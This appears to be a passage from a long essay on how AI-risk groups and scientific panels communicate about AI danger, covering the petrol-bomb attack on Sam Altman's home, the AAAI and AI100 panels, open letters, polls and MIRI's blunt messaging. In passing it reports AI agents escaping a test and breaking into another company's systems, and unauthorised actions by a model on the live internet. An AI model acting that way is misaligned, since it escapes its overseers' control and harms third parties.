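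A group that wants strangers to believe its long-term forecasts has to earn their trust with short-term ones. It could predict which tasks AI will be able to do by next summer, or how often models will try to escape monitoring in a specified test, and publish its misses. Karnofsky asked the institute for something similar in 2012, when he complained that it avoided "feedback loops", meaning goals that outsiders could see it meet or miss. Marcus warns that too many false alarms will lead people to ignore the real danger when it comes. A public record of results would at least let people count the false alarms.

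### Violence and the campaign groups

Early on 10 April 2026, someone threw a petrol bomb at Sam Altman's home in San Francisco and set fire to an exterior gate. No one was hurt. Less than an hour later, police arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, outside OpenAI's headquarters. Prosecutors say he had threatened to burn the building down and was carrying a document in which he named AI executives and warned of humanity's "impending extinction". The authorities say he also wrote that if he was going to urge others to kill, he had to set the example himself (Newsmax's *Man Charged in Attack on Sam Altman's Home* (2026)).

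The courts have established very little so far. Moreno-Gama pleaded not guilty in May to state charges including attempted murder and attempted arson, and also faces federal charges over the weapon and damage to property, according to WTOP News' *Man accused of attacking OpenAI CEO Sam Altman’s home pleads not guilty* (2026). His public defender, Diamond Ward, says he had been campaigning for peaceful measures on AI and acted during a mental health crisis. She describes the case as "a property crime, at best". In July the court heard that he had a diagnosis that could qualify him for treatment instead of prosecution, but the defence was not seeking this at the time. A preliminary hearing, where a judge decides whether the evidence justifies a trial, was scheduled for 19 August, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026).

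Some reports made the official position sound firmer than it was. Newsmax quoted the federal prosecutor Craig Missakian as saying that his office would treat the attack as domestic terrorism. Fox News' *Suspect in Sam Altman Molotov cocktail plot cries meltdown, not attempted murder* (2026) quoted him more fully, as saying that his office would do so if the evidence showed that Moreno-Gama was trying to change public policy or coerce officials.

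Campaign groups condemned the attack at once. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, said that violence and intimidation had no place in the debate. PauseAI had more to explain, because Moreno-Gama had joined its online forum about two years earlier and posted 34 messages. It said he had no role in the group and that none of the messages explicitly called for violence, though it had flagged one as "ambiguous". Shapira, in *Are AI Doomers “Calling for Violence” Against AI CEOs*, was less guarded and called him a member in the sense that he had joined the forum. Anyone could join, so his membership is weak evidence of what PauseAI teaches, but newspaper readers still see the group named alongside him.

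Shapira recorded that programme with Steven Balik, an investor who bets against companies' shares. Balik called Yudkowsky an "esoterrorist" and objected to a 2023 article in *Time* in which Yudkowsky argued for an international ban on large AI training runs. Yudkowsky wrote that governments should be willing to enforce the ban by bombing an illegal data centre. Critics were bound to quote this, but he was proposing that states use force under a treaty, as they might against a secret nuclear programme, and was not inviting anyone to attack an executive.

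Believing that AI may kill everyone does not settle what a person should do about it. Killing one executive would leave OpenAI and every other company still building AI, and would make a treaty harder to win. A more careful critic could still say that the ideas themselves lead to violence. *On AI Doom*, an essay from May 2026, points out that the beliefs in Moreno-Gama's writings were not far from those of many leading voices in the field. Altman, however, did not draw that link. He wrote after the attack that he had underestimated "the power of words and narratives" and wanted calmer rhetoric, but also that much criticism of the industry was sincere and that fear of AI was justified (SFist's *Young Man Who Allegedly Came From Texas to Kill Sam Altman* (2026)).

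Critics also bring up the Zizians, a small group that the authorities call extremist and link to six deaths since 2022. The Independent's *Members of Zizians group attend hearing ahead of Maryland trespassing trial* describes them as young computer scientists with radical beliefs about veganism, gender identity and AI. Two of the dead were members. One died during an attack on a Californian landlord, and a border agent shot the other in Vermont in January 2025, in a gunfight that also killed the agent David Maland. The other three were the landlord, who was killed later, and the parents of Michelle Zajko, a member of the group.

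As of January 2026, no trial had settled who was responsible for any of the deaths. Prosecutors were seeking the death penalty against Teresa Youngblut over the Vermont shooting, and she had pleaded not guilty. Another member was charged with murdering the landlord. The Independent mentions no charges over the deaths of Zajko's parents, although investigators had called Zajko a person of interest. The alleged leader, Jack LaSota, was awaiting trial with Zajko and a third member on trespassing, weapons and drug charges. None of the victims worked in AI. The case shows that some people with strong views about AI have joined a dangerous group, but it is poor evidence that warnings about extinction caused the deaths.

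### How a radical wing affects moderates

Experiments on other movements suggest that radicals sometimes help moderates. In two online experiments, Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022) had 2,772 people read about a moderate faction in the animal-rights or climate movement alongside a second faction that was either moderate or radical. Support for the moderate faction was higher when the other one used radical tactics, but not when it only had radical aims. The radical tactics made the moderates look more reasonable by comparison.

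Ostarek and colleagues (2024) found a similar pattern outside the laboratory. After Just Stop Oil blocked the motorway around London, people who had become more aware of the group also became more supportive of the more moderate Friends of the Earth. But blocking a road is far less extreme than attempted murder. In Barcelona in May 2016, riots over the eviction of a squat broke out during a survey, which let Muñoz and Anduiza (2019) compare people questioned just before and just after. Support for the 15-M protest movement was about 12 percentage points lower after the riots, though it did not fall among core supporters.

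The contrast effect depends on an audience that can tell the factions apart. British voters had known Friends of the Earth for decades, whereas many Americans probably first heard of PauseAI in a report about a petrol bomb. The Barcelona result is therefore probably the better guide for AI groups, at least straight after an attack. Even if the attack damaged these groups, 77% of respondents in Quinnipiac's September poll, five months later, wanted AI development slowed or stopped. The pollsters did not ask what people thought of the groups campaigning for this.

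### Whether advocacy costs scientists trust

Researchers who join a campaign often worry that the public will stop seeing them as scientists. Kotcher and colleagues (2017) tested this on 1,235 Americans, who each read one of six statements by an invented climate scientist, ranging from plain information to support for a particular policy. The scientist was equally credible in five of the six, including when he called for limits on carbon dioxide from power stations. He lost credibility only when he called for more nuclear power stations. None of the statements changed trust in climate scientists generally.

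Audiences seem to tolerate advocacy but may object to a particular remedy. Asking for safety tests that most people already support is probably a small risk to a computer scientist's credibility, while proposing to bomb data centres is a larger one. However, the experiment used a single short statement, and Americans already view AI scientists more negatively than climate scientists, so AI researchers may start with less goodwill.

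Taking a party's side is riskier. Zhang (2023) told some Americans that the journal *Nature* had endorsed Joe Biden for president. Trump supporters who learned this trusted *Nature* much less, requested fewer of its articles on vaccines and trusted scientists in general less, while Biden supporters hardly changed their views. American liberals and conservatives differed little in how much they worried about AI in 2023, but they differ more now. Campaigners who appear with Bernie Sanders to call for a ban on superintelligence gain a hearing in Congress, but they therefore risk alienating Republicans, whose votes a ban would probably need.

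## How organisations have tried to avoid sensationalism

In 2008 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the main scientific society in the field, set up a panel on AI's long-term future. Public anxiety was growing, and AAAI asked the panel to address "the myths and potential realities" behind it. The panel's conclusions were mostly reassuring. Other organisations have since tried to keep the discussion sober by choosing milder words, publishing disagreements, changing names and pictures, and asking ordinary people what they think, but hardly any of them measured whether it worked.

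### Two panels that reassured the public

Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, then AAAI's president, commissioned the study and chaired the panel with Bart Selman of Cornell University. AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* names 25 participants. They talked by email and telephone for several months, then met in February 2009 at Asilomar in California, where biologists had discussed the dangers of genetic engineering in 1975. The chairs did not want to make too much of the comparison. The biologists had met around the time of a moratorium on their research, while AI researchers called their progress "somewhat disappointing".

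In *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, Horvitz and Selman (2009) reported overall scepticism among panel members about an intelligence explosion, a "coming singularity" and any large-scale loss of control. The subgroup on these questions suggested telling outsiders about "the low likelihood of the radical outcomes" and turning attention to nearer problems. Some members also wanted research to define an intelligence explosion properly and so help to show how likely one was, which means the panel was ready to call the likelihood low before anyone had estimated it.

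The public first heard about the meeting from The New York Times, which reported on it on 25 July 2009, before the chairs had published their findings. The article opened with a robot that recharges itself, computer viruses that nobody can stop and Predator drones. Its headline was *Scientists Worry Machines May Outsmart Man*, but the reporter noted that the researchers "generally discounted the possibility of highly centralized superintelligences". Horvitz, commenting on the people making the predictions, told the newspaper that "technologists are replacing religion", a remark that Strudelkugel picked out for readers of the technology site Slashdot.

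At least one panellist, David McAllester, who ran a computer science institute in Chicago, did not share the official scepticism. *The Singularity* (2009), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, describes a conversation in which he said that computers could out-think people within a couple of decades and would definitely do so eventually. Horvitz and Selman had written only of "overall" scepticism, which allows for dissent, but readers could not learn from their report that a panellist held this view, or how many others agreed.

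In *Intelligence Explosion*, a set of slides looking back on the panel, Selman recalled that warnings had come from outside the field and had struck its members as "too alarmist". Five years later, a good fraction of AI researchers had changed their minds, mainly because machine perception had started to work.

Horvitz then designed the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence, a Stanford University project that appoints a new panel to assess AI about every five years. The first panel, led by Peter Stone of the University of Texas, had 17 members and considered life in a typical North American city in 2030. Five of them had also sat on the AAAI panel, so their reassurance was not fully independent of the AAAI's.

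*Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030* (2016), a report from the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence, found "no cause for concern that AI is an imminent threat to humankind". It added that a race of superhuman robots was not on the horizon "or probably even possible". It also warned that responding to AI mainly with fear would slow the technology or drive it underground, which would hold back work on making it safe.

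The panel deliberately gave little weight to views it considered too optimistic or too pessimistic. This kept the report sober, but it is a poor way to judge whether something extreme might happen, because it discounts from the start the people who think it might.

Journalists repeated the message cheerfully. Digital Trends' *Stanford study concludes next generation of robots won’t try to kill us* relied on another magazine's account of the report and told readers that they could "all take a breath". But in an MIT Technology Review article reposted by the site gotcha!, the physicist Max Tegmark called the claim about superhuman robots controversial. The Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell agreed that there was no imminent threat but questioned whether the report was too rosy.

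Oren Etzioni, a member of both panels, defended the reassuring view in MIT Technology Review (2016) with a survey of AAAI's fellows. Of the 80 who replied, none expected superintelligence within ten years, and 92.5% thought it was more than 25 years away or would never arrive. But a danger can be just as serious if it arrives later. Dafoe and Russell (2016) replied in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* that it was "better to acknowledge the risks than to deny them". Etzioni later apologised for quoting an anonymous fellow who compared the philosopher Nick Bostrom to Donald Trump, a comparison that made sober discussion harder.

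Some of what the two panels wrote has aged well:

| Panel | Statement | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2009 | Large-scale loss of control is unlikely | It has not happened, but agents have escaped a test and broken into another company |
| 2009 | Malicious software might one day learn and reason | Correct |
| 2016 | AI is not an imminent threat to humankind | Correct for the ten years since |
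| 2016 | Each use of AI needs years of specialised research | True then, but one chatbot now does thousands of jobs |
| 2016 | Superhuman robots are probably impossible | Unproven, and much harder to defend |
| 2016 | Self-driving cars will make traffic jams obsolete by 2030 | Very unlikely |

The 2016 panel expected too much of self-driving cars and too little of general-purpose software, so general caution doesn't explain its mistakes. Its description of the AI of its own day was well founded. Its weakest sentence was about what was possible at all, a question that a forecast to 2030 did not need to address.

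The study's later panels changed their tone. According to Stanford HAI's *The latest chapter in a 100-year study*, the second panel concluded in 2021 that the field had reached a turning point and that people had to pay attention to how others were abusing AI. The third panel, led by Michael Wooldridge of Oxford University, reported in November 2026. Smith (2026) gives its twelve main points in *AI100 longitudinal study examines how AI has entered the mainstream*, including that risks "once seen as pure science fiction are now emerging".

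Wooldridge's panel also admitted that its predecessor had not foreseen ChatGPT, which appeared about a year after the 2021 report. It warned that its own report would be out of date by the time anyone read it, according to Infobae's *Stanford midió cinco años de inteligencia artificial* (2026). In a talk announced in Stanford HAI's *AI100* (2026), Wooldridge planned to ask why the field's insiders had underestimated what larger models would be able to do. These admissions should make the project more believable, because they go against its interest in looking authoritative. The hundred-year schedule makes them hard to avoid, since each panel has to read the last one's predictions.

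### Two letters and a sentence

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that Tegmark helped to found, tried to find wording that both worried and unworried scientists would sign. Its *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015) called for research on how to gain AI's benefits "while avoiding potential pitfalls", without predicting disaster.

*Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), from CSER, a Cambridge centre that studies existential risk, lists the president of AAAI and all three founders of DeepMind as signatories, alongside Bostrom, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Stephen Hawking. More than 70 researchers had signed the letter by 11 January 2015, and the total eventually passed 11,000. Russell, Dietterich and colleagues (2015), including Horvitz and Selman, printed it in *AI Magazine*. Six years earlier, Horvitz and Selman had chaired the panel that advised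 scientists to explain how unlikely the radical outcomes were.

The letter's mild wording did not prevent alarmist coverage. Popular Science's *An Open Letter To Everyone Tricked Into Fearing Artificial Intelligence* complained that CNET and the BBC had presented the letter as a frantic warning without quoting any of the researchers behind it. In December Robert Atkinson, the head of a Washington think tank, called the growing interest in beneficial AI "Luddite-induced paranoia". In *Think-tank dismisses leading AI researchers as luddites*, Russell and Tegmark (2015) called it bizarre to describe the people who build AI as its enemies.

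The letter did better with its intended audience. Within days, Elon Musk gave the institute $10 million for research, and Russell and Tegmark reported that funding and research grew substantially that year. Nobody can say how much of this would have happened anyway, but the letter made it respectable for mainstream scientists to sign alongside Bostrom.

In March 2023 the institute published a longer and more alarming letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. It called on laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and asked whether people should risk losing control of their civilisation. More than 30,000 people signed it, though the list of signatories initially included false names.

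The linguist Emily Bender, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and two colleagues, whose research this letter cited, said it spread fear and hype while ignoring harms that companies were already causing. Yudkowsky refused to sign because he thought it understated the danger and proposed too little. No major laboratory paused, but the letter did get people talking about a pause. Pollsters soon found majorities in favour of one, though they don't seem to have measured support beforehand.

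Two months later the Center for AI Safety cut the message to one 22-word sentence, which said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. The centre explained that people found the most severe risks difficult to talk about, and that it wanted to open up discussion. The sentence gave no deadline, probability or remedy, so Geoffrey Hinton, who had just left Google to speak freely, could sign it alongside Sam Altman, who planned to keep developing AI. This made the list of signatures impressive, but it also let each signatory keep their own idea of what a "priority" required.

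Within days, Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, showed the full sentence to 2,407 American adults. It recruited them online and adjusted the results statistically to match the population. The results were:

- 59% agreed with the statement and 26% disagreed.
- When the question was about support instead of agreement, 58% supported it and 22% opposed it.
- Adults aged 18 to 24 were the most likely to disagree, but a majority of every age group still agreed.
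- 68% worried "only a little bit" or not at all about the effects of AI on their daily lives.

People can agree with the statement without expecting to die. Rethink Priorities also asked people for the percentage chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The mean answer was 26%, but a few high answers pulled it up. The median was 15%, the most common answer was about 1%, and an estimated 13% of people would say exactly zero. A newspaper could honestly report any one of these figures, and readers' impression of public opinion would depend on which one it chose.

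The form of the question also affected the answers. In an earlier survey that offered answers in words, Rethink Priorities estimated that 66% of Americans thought extinction by AI was "not at all likely". People who would choose that answer may write 5% or 10% when a survey asks for a number.

Researchers later asked a new sample to explain their answers, and the comparison with pandemics and nuclear war proved to be a weakness. Among those who disagreed with the statement, 36% said that other problems mattered more, and many of them named those two dangers or climate change. About 23% said that AI would not cause extinction and 22% that it was not a threat yet, while only 3% dismissed the idea as science fiction. The comparison was meant to show how serious the risk was, but it led some readers to rank the dangers and put AI last.

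Rethink Priorities tested no other wording, so none of this shows that one sentence works better than a long letter. The statement did succeed as a reference point, since newspapers were still using it three years later to identify who had warned of extinction.

### Reports that print the disagreement

Governments at the 2023 Bletchley Park summit commissioned the *International AI Safety Report*, a review of the evidence written by experts who disagree with one another. An interim edition appeared in May 2024, and the first full edition followed in January 2025.

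The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) treats the worst outcomes as uncertain. It lists loss of control, large-scale job losses and AI-enabled hacking or biological attacks as risks that "could emerge" and whose likelihood "is debated among researchers". It explains that experts often disagree because they have different expectations about what society will do to limit the risks, how well those measures will work and how quickly AI will improve.

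Readers learn more from an explanation of experts' views than from a percentage. Two researchers may agree about what a machine could do and still give very different odds of catastrophe, because one trusts governments to act in time and the other does not. The International AI Safety Report of January 2025 said that some experts considered loss of control implausible, some considered it likely, and others thought it had a modest likelihood but deserved attention because it would be so severe.

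McAllester's minority view would have had a place in a report like this, but "some experts" could mean three people or three hundred. The UN's climate panel avoids part of this problem by tying its words to numbers, so that "likely" means a probability of at least 66%. Climate scientists can work out such figures from long records, but AI researchers have nothing similar for superintelligence.

Admitting uncertainty does not seem to reduce trust in speakers much, though the wording matters. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles et al., 2020) reports five experiments with 5,780 people, one of them on the BBC News website. Giving a numerical range around a figure such as the unemployment rate lowered trust only slightly, while saying in words that the figure was uncertain lowered it more. If this carries over to AI, phrases such as "debated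 among researchers" may reduce trust a little, but the experiments concerned facts that statisticians can measure, so they are only loosely comparable to debates about AI.

The United Nations has since copied the approach. In 2025 the General Assembly set up the Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence and told it to record disagreements as well as consensus, and to inform policy without prescribing it. Its *Preliminary Report* (2026) appeared in July, and the panel plans updates through the year because a single annual report would become outdated. It is unknown whether either report changes what the public believes. Both mainly serve governments, and most people will only encounter them in brief news coverage, which is likely to leave out the disagreements.

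### What to call it

In February 2025 Britain's technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The government said the institute would focus on serious dangers such as weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child abuse, and would not work on bias or freedom of speech. The word "safety" had covered everything from offensive chatbot replies to human extinction, and ministers who wanted to look practical had reason to prefer "security", which the military and police already used.

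Critics objected to what the change left out. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies technology and society, was concerned that the government had explicitly dropped bias from the Security Institute's work. The Security Institute has continued to work on machines that slip out of control, and it reported unauthorised actions by Claude Mythos 5 on the live internet. The new name may have helped it discuss such dangers without sounding like a campaign group, but no published research seems to have compared public trust in the two names.

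The United States also removed "safety" from its institute's name, which became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025. But in September 2026, an executive order directed federal agencies to use a more dramatic term, "Super Intelligence", for AI of any kind, without changing the legal definition, as the law firm Arnold & Porter explains in *What's In A Name?* (2026).

The word "superintelligence" now has two meanings, which makes warnings about it harder to follow. Researchers use it only for machines that nobody has built yet, but in official American usage a program that sorts letters for the tax office now counts as Super Intelligence. A voter who hears that senators want to ban superintelligence could reasonably think they mean ChatGPT, and a voter who finds ChatGPT harmless could decide that superintelligence is harmless too. Pollsters will have to define the word each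 time they use it.

### Better stories and pictures

In 2018 the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences, published *Portrayals and perceptions of AI and why they matter* with the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence at Cambridge. The report came from a series of workshops on the stories people know before they read any news about AI. The participants concluded that popular stories in the English-speaking West concentrate on human-shaped robots and swing between extreme hopes and extreme fears. They worried that this could mislead public debate and so distort research funding and regulation. They recommended a wider range of stories and more conversation between researchers and the public.

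The project took hope as seriously as fear, since stories in which AI cures everything can mislead ministers as badly as stories about killer robots. Its main claim, that stories shape policy, is difficult to test, and the Royal Society supported it with examples and argument, though an experiment would have been more convincing. Treating a frightening story as a communication problem is also risky, because the story may prove accurate. In 2018, a story about AI agents escaping from a laboratory and breaking into another company's computers would have looked like the kind of fiction the workshops were meant to discourage.

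Better Images of AI, which the British non-profit We and AI launched with several partners in 2021, commissions artists to make pictures of AI and gives them away free, so that picture editors in a hurry can use them instead of film robots. It advises against glowing brains, blue backgrounds full of falling code, and robot hands reaching towards human ones. It recommends pictures that show people, data, factories or the materials that computers consume.

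There is little reason to expect the library to change anyone's fear of extinction, since pictures of menacing robots did not affect opinion of AI in the experiment described earlier. The argument for the library is that its pictures are accurate. Someone who sees a picture of the workers who label data, or of the buildings that house the computers, learns something true about AI, even if they remain just as worried.

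### Asking the public

Wooldridge's panel complained that AI affects billions of people who have had almost no say in it. Infobae cites Pew figures showing that 56% of AI experts expect AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 17% of the public. Some people make their views known anyway, as graduates at the University of Arizona did in May 2026 when they booed Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, as he spoke about AI.

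Citizens' panels are a less sensational way to find out what people think. In a *deliberative poll*, a method that the political scientist James Fishkin developed, organisers survey a random sample of the population. The participants then read a briefing that advocates on different sides have checked, discuss it in small groups with a moderator, and question experts who disagree with one another. Afterwards, they answer the original questions again. The better studies also survey a control group twice, without the deliberation. In America in One Room, a 2019 event on national politics, 523 voters deliberated and 844 others served as the control group. The participants' views moved noticeably closer together on several divisive issues.

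Organisers have used similar methods for AI. In Britain, Connected by Data recruited 11 people by lottery in November 2023 to follow events held alongside the Bletchley Park summit and give their verdict. Belgium brought together 60 randomly chosen citizens over three weekends in 2024 to advise on European AI policy. The largest was a deliberative poll that Meta ran with Fishkin's laboratory at Stanford in late 2023, with 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States.

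None of the three concentrated on superintelligence. Meta, which sells chatbots, chose the subject for its participants, who discussed how chatbots should behave, including whether they should imitate people. The British panel was too small to measure changes in opinion, but its members, strangers with no technical background, were able to follow the arguments and agree on recommendations within a few days.

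*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, a Harvard survey, comes closest to studying a measured discussion of extinction. Its audience was self-selected and raised its estimates of the risk after a talk about a book that argues one side. A random sample that heard both sides might raise its estimates less, or lower them. Without such a study, nobody knows whether careful discussion makes the public more or less afraid of AI.

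Even a successful panel changes only its participants' minds. Everyone else hears about it from a news report, if at all, and has to decide whether to trust 60 strangers who spent three weekends on a subject they had not studied before.

### Saying it bluntly

MIRI's early reputation had suffered because its claims were strange, but it decided not to soften them. In January 2024 its chief executive, Malo Bourgon, announced that it would prioritise policy and public communication over technical research, which it no longer expected to succeed in time. In May, Gretta Duleba set out a communications strategy that aimed to persuade the major powers to shut down the development of the most advanced AI. The tone would be direct, because Duleba thought audiences could tell when someone was trying to manage their reactions.

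Nate Soares, MIRI's president, gave the fullest defence of this in the 2025 essay *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*. He argued that people worried about AI often present their fear as an embarrassing quirk, and that listeners then treat it as one. In his experience, officials responded better when he stated the danger plainly, as a sensible concern. This evidence comes only from his own conversations, and people who were put off may not have told him.

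Soares and Yudkowsky then made the conclusion the title of a book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). The title omits the book's condition that the superintelligence is built with anything like current techniques and understanding. That condition leaves open the possibility that people could one day build it safely.

The book reached The New York Times bestseller list and won praise from people outside the field, including Ben Bernanke, a former head of the US central bank, and the actor Stephen Fry. Many reviewers rejected it. *New Scientist* declared in the headline of its review that AI was not going to kill everyone, and Adam Becker attacked the argument in *The Atlantic*. Some of the more useful criticism came from people who take existential risk seriously, such as the philosopher William MacAskill, who found the book's arguments disappointing and thought they did not justify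 such near-certainty.

Bluntness therefore got MIRI a large audience, including people who had never considered the subject, but it is less clear that it persuaded them. In the message tests described earlier, extinction was the least compelling theme, and "everyone dies" states that theme about as plainly as possible. American politicians proposed a ban on superintelligence a year after the book came out, but the July break-ins and the resignations had already happened, and no one can separate their influence from the book's.

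Unlike the other methods, MIRI's approach leaves nobody wondering what its leaders say in private. Critics call them wrong, arrogant or a cult, but could hardly accuse them of playing down what they believe.

### Two ways to lose an audience

Organisations that soften a warning usually do so because they are afraid of overstating it. People who are told that disaster is near may stop listening when nothing happens, as many did after the alarm over GPT-2. The mistake of understating a risk gets less attention, though there is a well-documented example from Britain.

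In 1990, during an epidemic of "mad cow disease", the agriculture minister John Gummer offered his small daughter a beefburger in front of the cameras to show that beef was safe. In March 1996 the government announced that people had probably caught a fatal brain disease from infected cattle. A public inquiry under Lord Phillips reported in 2000 that ministers and officials had believed the risk to people was remote and had not lied, but had been so anxious to prevent panic that they kept reassuring the public. People nonetheless felt betrayed after the 1996 announcement, and had less trust in official statements about risk.

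The two AI panels were in a similar position. Their members sincerely thought the radical outcomes unlikely, and they worried about what frightened people might do to their field. If AI causes a catastrophe, survivors will not see "no cause for concern" as an honest mistake by careful scientists, even though it referred only to an imminent threat. AI companies are more exposed, because Jacob Coxon has already accused their executives of sounding calmer in the press than they do among themselves. A company can survive being wrong about a danger, but it would find it much harder to explain why its staff were privately discussing human extinction while its spokespeople talked about productivity.

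Understatement can also come to light much faster than exaggeration. A single event, or one employee's post on X, can expose an understatement overnight, while an exaggerated forecast without a date can go unrefuted for decades because years without the predicted event are weak evidence against it. This gives speakers who care about their credibility a reason to lean towards disclosure, but not to claim more than they know. MIRI's critics mostly object to how certain it is, and someone can disclose a grave fear without being certain.

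Research on weather warnings suggests that warnings work better when they state the probability of the event. LeClerc and Joslyn (2015), in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making*, had people decide night after night whether to salt a town's roads, using advice that sometimes gave false alarms. Both very high and very low false-alarm rates led to worse decisions, and lowering the rate slightly made no significant difference. Adding the probability of frost helped more, making people more likely to follow the advice and improving their decisions. However, participants soon learned whether the roads had frozen, so they could adjust their trust before the next forecast.
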